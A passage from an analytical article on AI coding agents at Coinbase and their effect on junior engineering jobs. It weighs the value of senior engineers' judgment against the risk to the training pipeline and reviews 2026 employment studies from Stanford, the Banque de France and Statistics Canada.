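Taste, in this sense, is the ability to tell which of several working solutions is worth keeping, or whether a feature is worth building. It matters more when code is quick to produce. An engineer who needed a day to write one version of a page rarely had to choose among five, but with agents she may have to do so several times in a morning.

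"Battle scars" are the lessons engineers learn from past failures. A reviewer who once had to refund German customers over a misread decimal comma will check for that mistake without being told. Someone who has spent a night restoring a failed exchange will ask where the backup is.

But neither quality depends only on years of work. An engineer can spend 15 years on games and never handle a withdrawal, and a graduate from Berlin might spot the comma immediately. If Coinbase judges these qualities by seniority, it will sometimes pick the wrong person.

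Engineers can also write down much of what they learned from experience, as they did in the rules for the Figma-to-code agent. The more thoroughly senior engineers do this, the less Coinbase needs them for familiar problems. They remain valuable for failures nobody has thought to list, which may be the most expensive ones in finance.

Taste is harder to write down and test. A manager who can't explain why one engineer's judgment is better can call it taste, and may be favoring people who think as they do. Coinbase could check whether seniority matters as much as Witoff believes by planting faults in a set of agents' pull requests, giving the same set to junior and senior engineers, and comparing how many faults each group finds.

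### Where the next senior engineers come from

Today's senior engineers mostly learned the job as juniors, by fixing small bugs and having someone more experienced show them what they had missed. Companies now give those small fixes to AI agents.

The damage from cutting junior jobs would take a long time to appear. Suppose a company has 100 senior engineers, 5% of them leave each year, and a junior needs eight years to become senior. If the company stops hiring juniors, those already in training can replace the seniors who leave for up to eight years. Over the next eight years, the number of senior engineers falls to about 66. The company saves money from the first year, but by the time it notices a shortage, any new juniors will need another eight years to become senior.

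One company can hire senior engineers whom others have trained, but if every company relies on this, there will be nobody to hire. Even before AI, employers had some reason to leave training to others, because a junior engineer might move to a competitor as soon as she became useful. But juniors used to offset part of the cost of their training by doing simple work. If an AI agent does that work for a few dollars, the net cost of training them is much higher.

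The most hopeful reply is that companies will need fewer senior engineers in eight years. AI has improved so quickly that this could easily be right. But then experience would be valuable to Coinbase only until agents acquire judgment of their own. A company that expects this has less reason to worry about its future supply of senior engineers, but also less reason to build its whole structure around them.

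Juniors may also learn faster. With agents, a new engineer can see more projects in a year than her predecessors did in three, and can ask an LLM to explain any line. But someone who only supervises agents may not get the practice writing and reading code that reviewers need. The tools are too new for anyone to have gone from junior to senior with them, so neither view has been properly tested.

Witoff said that many junior jobs went, not all of them. Coinbase may still be training enough people for its own needs.

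### What employment studies have found

If AI is letting companies do without junior staff, the effect should also show up outside Coinbase. Economists have looked for it mainly by comparing jobs with different levels of exposure to AI, meaning how many of a job's tasks AI can do.

The best-known evidence for an effect comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. In August 2026 they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Their earlier work used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers, and compared workers within the same firms. This method is useful for a case like Coinbase's because it shows no effect if a firm has a bad year and cuts everyone equally. A gap appears only if young people in exposed jobs do worse than their colleagues.

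The 19% is a relative gap, so it doesn't mean that employers dismissed 19% of these workers. If employment grew from 100 to 123 in the comparison group and stayed at 100 in exposed jobs, the gap would also be about 19%, even if nobody had lost a job. The title of the August paper begins *No Widespread Displacement*, so the paper doesn't claim that AI is putting large numbers of people out of work overall.

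The Banque de France reported a similar pattern in its paper *Generative AI* (2026). Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen. Employers there seem to be adjusting by hiring fewer beginners and keeping their existing staff.

A Statistics Canada study, by contrast, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, published by Head Topics in November 2026. Hiring of young people had fallen, but this included jobs with little exposure to AI. For example, if hiring drops by 20% among young programmers and by 18% among young cooks, AI can explain at most a small part of the programmers' drop. Something else, such as a weak economy, must have affected both groups.

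The starting date is a further problem because ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, after interest rates had risen sharply that year and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Software jobs are among the most exposed to AI, and they were also among the most affected by the rate rises and overhiring. Comparing workers within a firm removes only some of this distortion, because a firm that needs to save money may stop hiring juniors first whether or not it uses AI.

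AI has probably made it somewhat harder for young people to get started in exposed occupations, at least in the United States and France. This makes Witoff's account of the junior jobs easier to believe. But where the studies find an effect, it is mostly a gradual decline in hiring. Coinbase dismissed 700 people at once, in several departments, about four months after a quarter in which it lost $667 million. That looks more like its earlier layoffs than the slow change in the employment data.
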